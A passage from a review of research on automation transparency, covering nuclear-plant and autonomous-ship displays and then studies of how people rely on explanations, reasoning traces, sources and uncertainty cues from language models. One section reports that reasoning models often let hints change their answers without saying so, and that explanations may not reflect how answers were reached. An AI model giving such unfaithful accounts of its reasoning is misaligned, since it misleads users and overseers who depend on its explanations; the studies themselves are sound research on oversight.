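With the agent's displays, crews also made fewer checks of information about the plant, and they rated their own performance no higher.

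Skraaning and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. Distraction fits the results better than overload, because crews reported no higher workload and achieved just as many of their goals. Looking at the agent's displays left them less time to look at the plant's displays.

Trust is another possible explanation. According to Jamieson's slides, the displays increased operators' trust in the automation. The agent also did some basic monitoring for deviations, so crews who could see it working smoothly may have left more of the monitoring to it, as the attention view predicts. But in the experiment with Army aviators, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) found no significant increase in trust from transparency alone (p = .098).

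The operators liked the displays, even though they noticed fewer deviations when using them. They thought the displays gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen next. Their main complaints were that they didn't know what to do when the agent paused and that they wanted more control over it. A designer who relied on these opinions would have learned about the trouble with pauses, but wouldn't have found out that operators were missing deviations.

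The crews do not seem to have lost track of the plant altogether. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the results for cases in which operators had fallen out of the loop, using awareness scores, task performance, experts' judgements, recordings and interviews. They found 17 probable cases and 127 in which operators had stayed in the loop. After experts examined the 17 more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the performance loss they had expected under such heavy automation had not occurred.

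This experiment is not enough to establish a general rule about agents. The operators were new to automation that actively controlled a whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity, any of which could have changed how useful the agent's displays were.

Accounts of the experiment differ on what it compared. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe crews monitoring the agent with and without its dedicated displays. Their account is more likely, because Jamieson and Skraaning list the transparency of the automation among the things the experiment varied. However, Jamieson's slides contrast performance with Plant Automation and performance in a "no PA condition", which suggests that one condition had no agent at all. If so, crews may have missed deviations because they had handed the work to the agent, regardless of what the displays showed.

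### Navigators and a ship that avoids collisions by itself

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested their ship displays in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* by asking 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing in 16 traffic situations. The situations had two levels of complexity, and the displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

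Greater transparency improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed understanding, and transparency mostly did not prevent this. However, with more transparency, the navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic, which is comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of awareness.

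More information did not always help navigators, who took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. This delay seems to be the effect on task performance that *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* lists among the experiment's findings.

The delay matters less when the system plans further ahead. Two ships approaching each other at a combined speed of 30 knots get about 150 metres closer in ten seconds. An extra ten seconds of reading would hardly matter if the ships were still several miles apart, but it could be serious if a small boat appeared close ahead in a narrow channel. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful when using transparency for time-critical work.

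As in Boyce's experiment with the robotic squad member, the answers show that the navigators understood the display, but not whether they would have stopped the ship from making a dangerous turn.

*Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* describes a study in a more realistic setting, in which navigators tried a mock-up of a decision aid in a full-mission simulator. The aid's suggested route appeared on the ship's electronic chart, with symbols for approaching vessels. Afterwards, the researchers asked the navigators how trustworthy and interpretable the system was. The answers can help designers improve the aid, but the nuclear operators liked displays that did not help them, which suggests that such answers are a poor guide to performance.

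### Why the results might differ between plants and ships

The component displays put much of their information next to the equipment it described. An operator could see in one place that a controller was opening a valve and how much was flowing through it. To check the whole-plant agent, the operator had to compare a step on one screen with readings on other screens from many parts of the plant.

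The ship system also controlled something large, but its decisions were probably easier to check. A planned turn involves a limited number of nearby vessels. A navigator can check the turn against those vessels' positions and courses, and against the international rules for avoiding collisions, which navigators already know.

The nuclear experiments cannot show whether the size of the automation or the layout of the displays made the difference, because both changed together. Jamieson's slides list the choice between integrated and separate displays as a design decision for the whole-plant agent. Researchers could test the effect of layout by giving crews the same agent with two layouts, one marking its actions on the ordinary plant displays and the other showing them on separate screens. If crews noticed more deviations with the integrated layout, the layout was at least part of the problem.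 If they missed just as many, the cause is more likely to be the size of the agent's job or the crews' trust in it.

Checking a ship's decisions may also be harder in practice than it was for the 34 navigators. Van de Merwe's *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes operators who supervise ships remotely and take over when necessary. Without a view from the bridge, they would depend heavily on the ship's own sensors. If those sensors missed a small boat, the boat could be absent from both the system's plan and the supervisor's screen, and showing the system's reasoning would not reveal the mistake.

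### Rare failures, long shifts and practice

Laboratory findings about automation do not always carry over to control rooms. In many laboratory studies, a higher degree of automation improves routine work but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning's results from two nuclear simulator experiments on automated procedures did not fit this pattern. In one experiment, automation made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on how people handled failures, their awareness or their workload. But that experiment was very small, and most of its participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

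The laboratory evidence for the pattern, by contrast, comes mostly from students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis included anyone else. All these studies were about how much work to automate, but there is the same doubt about whether the results of transparency experiments hold for trained operators.

Automation rarely fails in the workplace, which is probably the most important difference from the laboratory. Suppose an aid gives advice 50 times a shift and is wrong once in 1,000 times. After ten shifts, about 61% of operators will not have seen it make a mistake. By the earlier arithmetic, checking this aid would be worth the effort only if a wrong choice lost at least 6,250 points instead of 100. Some mistakes in a nuclear plant are that serious, but an operator whose checks have never found an error may stop checking anyway.

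A transparent display might make this better or worse. It could remind operators that the system is fallible by revealing small mistakes that happen to do no harm, as in the vehicle task. But operators who see hundreds of sound explanations in a row could also become convinced that the next one will be sound.

None of these experiments tested failures this rare with trained operators. The nuclear crews did face malfunctions, but people in a simulator presumably expect something to go wrong. Accidents give some evidence about unexpected failures, though *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* observes that the research literature lacks accounts of crews' actual experience with intelligent automation. The 737 MAX accidents show the danger of hiding automation more clearly than the benefit of displaying it. According to Skraaning and colleagues, Boeing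 considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but then merged it with the warning for another system. A separate light might have helped the pilots, but the accidents can't show how well they would have used it.

Rare failures are hard to study because researchers can surprise each operator only once. If 50% of operators caught their first failure with a plain display and 70% with a transparent one, researchers would need about 90 operators for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If they split 34 navigators into two groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 32 percentage points either way.

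*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a more practical approach, in which researchers at Halden test operators one at a time in a compact laboratory. The tests involve failures that affect the automation as a system, including automatic systems that work against each other. The researchers also plan to test ways of helping operators handle these failures. Testing individuals gives more results from the same number of people, but it leaves out the help that crew members give one another.

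The experiments provide less evidence about long shifts, because none compared the start of a shift with its end. The Army aviators, for instance, worked in ten-minute blocks. Tired operators might benefit most from a display that does a calculation for them, but they might also be the most likely to accept its advice without reading it.

The vehicle experiment provides limited evidence on the effect of practice. Its fuller display helped students in their last 50 missions but not in their first 50. With practice, nuclear crews might learn to read the whole-plant agent's displays at a glance, which would leave them more time to watch the plant. They might also learn that the agent is almost always right and check it even less. Repeating the nuclear experiment with crews who had used the agent for several months would show which effect is larger.

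## Whether explanations from AI models show the same pattern

The Recommender's bar graphs show the values used in its calculation. A language model, an AI system that generates text, can also give reasons for its answers, but it generates them the same way as any other text, and they may not reflect how it produced the answer. Someone who finds the reasons sound may have checked an argument for the answer without checking how the model reached it.

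People nevertheless respond to these explanations much as operators respond to transparent displays. Explanations usually lead people to accept more of the AI's correct answers but seldom help them reject more of its wrong ones. In some experiments people also accepted more wrong answers, a worse result than in the vehicle task.

### How far an explanation reflects what the model does

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning (a reasoning trace) before they answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, and some prompts included a hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The share of traces that did ranged from 40% to 90% across models.

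A keyword count found that about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the answers that followed them, so someone who read only the answer would usually not learn that the hint had mattered. These rates depend on how researchers define acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

An incomplete explanation can still help people predict a system, which is half of the National Academies' definition of transparency. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the predictors'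 errors that the explanation removes:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the result is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so each model's explanations gave the predictors some information. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

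The predictors were also AI models, so the experiment shows that the information is there but not that people would use it. People may also expect too much of it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, and nine of them treated its responses as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers.

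### What research on earlier AI models found

Researchers found this pattern before AI chatbots became common. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments using a simple statistical model. Some participants could see the model's formula, while others saw only its estimates. Seeing a formula with few inputs helped people predict the model's estimates, but people who could see the formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

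Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged the tone of reviews in two of the tasks and answered questions from a law school entrance test in the third.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Neither an explanation from the AI nor a display of its confidence made a significant difference to this result. The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, so the comparison could miss a benefit that depends on the task.

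*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) states more generally that explanations reduce overreliance when verifying the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone.

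This is the same trade-off that determined whether checking the Recommender was worthwhile. Quicker checks help only if they also expose the error. The trade-off fits the first convoy experiment better than the vehicle task, where quicker checks did not lead people to reject more wrong advice.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each question, they read a response from an assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

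| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% | −0.3 | −0.6 | 58 |
| With explanation | 78% | 17% | −0.2 | −0.9 | 64 |
| With sources | 73% | 32% | 0.2 | −0.5 | 79 |
| With both | 80% | 23% | 0.1 | −0.8 | 82 |

(The d′ and c values here and in the next table are approximate, because they come from group averages.)

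The explanations mostly made people agree more, as the attention view predicts. They barely changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones (d′), which was already below zero. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones.

The sources helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, as transparency is supposed to do. People also took longer when they had sources, especially when Theta was wrong, perhaps because they then had a conflict to resolve. These results are closer to those of Mercado's experiment than to those of the vehicle task, probably because a link leads to evidence that doesn't depend on the system's answer.

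However, most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of this gap may exist because more careful people click more. The sources in the study were also real and mostly accurate, which users can't count on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they do little to support the answer.

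Whether an assistant should give explanations along with its sources depends on how often it is right. When people saw only the sources, they rejected 8.7 percentage points more of the wrong answers but accepted 6.5 points fewer of the right ones. If both mistakes are equally bad and these rates hold for other assistants, sources alone lead to more correct decisions only when the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. For a more accurate assistant, the explanations are worth keeping unless accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

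Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, and three questions are too few to rule out other differences between the two sets of questions. But the result suggests that an explanation can expose an error when it contains the evidence and the reader needs only simple arithmetic to see it.

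### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared four kinds of explanation for AI answers. They gave school leavers mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most could follow but not solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight AI answers, four of them correct, and judged whether each was correct. The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation: the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

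| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 46% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 49% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Full trace | 75% | 46% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 42% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. Their d′ was about as high as in the group that saw the two-sided explanation, and both groups judged 60.4% of answers correctly. These figures don't support the paper's conclusions that traces lead people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right from wrong. The result for traces is almost exactly what the vehicle experiments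 found: a higher hit rate, an unchanged correct rejection rate and a shift towards agreement.

Of the two explanations, only the two-sided one improved both rates, which makes it the better choice where accepting a wrong answer would have serious consequences. This result also gives some support to Miller's argument that people need the evidence against a recommendation as well as the evidence for it. But the two-sided group rejected wrong answers only seven percentage points more often than the answer-only group. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance alone gives that difference a margin of error of at least 14 points.

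People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the trace in only 57%, although the trace led to slightly better judgements. When people found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, but they were right in only 56% of those cases.

A larger experiment found no improvement from explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

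Explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not raise agreement further, but they slowed people down. Timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared, word by word, so the recorded times omit much of the reading time and understate the delay.

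*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that people agreed with an AI more often when they saw its reasoning, even though they had been told that it lacked information they had. The information was about a feature called personality fit. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Brief reasoning was apparently enough to produce nearly the whole effect.

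In the convoy experiment, by contrast, showing the agent's reason helped people use what they knew, perhaps because the commander's messages could directly contradict that reason. Information about personality doesn't contradict reasoning that never mentions personality, so the reader has to notice that it is missing.

### Which flaws people notice

People are bad at noticing what is missing from an explanation, as the vehicle experiments suggested. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one moral judgement that an AI model had made about a picture and a short description, along with reasoning for it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants then judged whether the reasoning contained an error.

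| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.2 |
| Step missing | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

A missing step is equivalent to a missing storm symbol, and about 60% of people overlooked it even though the question prompted them to look for errors. People are least likely to notice this kind of error, yet Park and colleagues found that it was the most common flaw in the reasoning such models normally produce.

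Confident wording ("clearly", "without doubt") made people less likely to report an error, but did not change how much they agreed with the judgement or trusted the system. Park and colleagues describe this as less scrutiny. But they combine results for sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people more reluctant to report errors in general.

The layout of an explanation also matters. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, showed two groups, 204 people in total, the same reasoning from a language model. One group read it as text with headings and bullet points. The other saw it as a diagram, with claims in boxes and coloured lines showing which claims supported or opposed others. People answered each of 15 questions, looked at the reasoning, and could then change their answer. The reasoning led to a wrong answer on five of the questions.

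For verbal logic puzzles, the diagram made people 14 percentage points less likely to follow wrong reasoning. The difference was 20 points on the harder puzzles, and there was no benefit on the easy ones. For puzzles about visual patterns, however, people rejected right answers 19 points more often with the diagram than with text, and when the reasoning was wrong, they were 23 points less likely to reach the right answer.

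Wang and colleagues think the diagram works when its structure matches the problem's. In a logic puzzle, each line stands for an inference the reader can test. In a visual puzzle, the boxes describe shapes in words, which the reader has to keep translating back into the picture.

People reported more mental load with the diagram for both kinds of puzzle. They were less satisfied with it for the logic puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it for the visual ones, where it did harm. The nuclear crews who liked the whole-plant displays also misjudged how much the displays helped them. Everyone in this experiment saw some reasoning, so it can't show whether either format was better than the answer alone.

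### Stated uncertainty

Language models usually sound equally sure of everything, although their internal probabilities give some indication of which answers are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared those probabilities with people's confidence in the answers. Each of 301 people read 40 answers from one of three now-superseded models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

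To test how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% or 60%. These scores correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1 for the models and 0.3 for the people.

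Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer but no better at judging whether it was right. When people then had to answer multiple-choice questions themselves, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time and did about as well as the model alone. The paper does not report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so its results concern people's beliefs more than their reliance.

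In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. People adjusted their estimates to match the wording. The researchers then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than the estimates of people who had read ordinary explanations. This is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation using selected answers. Nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording reliably matched its confidence, or learned from experience to depend on it.

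*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested displays of uncertainty in an experiment with 192 people. They answered eight hard medical questions after reading a language model's response, which was wrong half the time, and they could also follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty display, another saw a single score for the whole response, a third saw a score for each argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

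| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| The whole response | 77% | 45% | 62% |
| Each argument | 82% | 48% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 43% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate or changed how long they took. Shading individual words was meant as a warning, but it made people agree more with the answers overall, and the increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. This may be because a few red words make the rest of the response look safe.

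People who saw a score for each argument followed fewer links and searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Their accuracy was not noticeably lower, so the reduced checking could count as saved effort, like the reduced use of the calculator in Loft's experiment. But they relied on the system's assessment of its own weaknesses instead of looking for as much outside evidence, and the researchers note that such assessments are often overconfident when the model is wrong.

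The vehicle experiment with confidence labels also found no overall gain, even though its labels were accurate. With language models, there is the further problem that the confidence itself is only moderately informative. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of the same kind as those by Steyvers and colleagues, and finds that models' confidence usually scores between 70% and 85% on realistic factual questions. A user who followed such a signal perfectly would still accept some wrong answers because the model was confident and reject some correct ones because it was not.

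### Effort, expertise and agents

There is much less evidence on workload for people using AI models than for operators. Kim and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues recorded time, Marusich and colleagues recorded part of it, and Wang and colleagues asked about mental load. None of these experiments gave people a second task. In the vehicle task, adding one led people to agree more quickly instead of judging better. Someone who consults a chatbot while writing a report or treating a patient is in a situation closer to that one than to answering eight questions with no other work.

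Most participants were members of the public recruited online, answering questions outside their expertise. Experts have more knowledge to check an explanation against, but the few results from medicine are not reassuring. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

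Language models increasingly work as agents that carry out a series of steps, which makes their users more like supervisors of automation. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested an agent that planned everyday tasks and then carried them out. Involving users in the planning raised their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and had no significant effect on their trust. These users had to review and edit the plan, which is more work than reading one, so the result doesn't show that displaying a plan alone raises workload.

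Prompting people to think harder about a plan doesn't reliably help either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people using an AI writing assistant judged its output less accurately when it contained planted errors. The group that received prompts about the plan's assumptions had the lowest adjusted accuracy, below the group that received no prompts. The order of the groups may be partly due to chance, but messages telling participants in the vehicle task to check carefully also didn't help.

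Participants in these experiments also saw errors more often than people usually do. Theta was wrong half the time, as were the AI answers about medicine and the entrance exam. Researchers use high error rates because if a model were right 98% of the time, about 85% of participants would see no mistakes in eight questions, and the experiment would produce almost no data on how people handle them. As with trained operators, none of these experiments shows how an explanation affects people when a system they have long found reliable makes a mistake.
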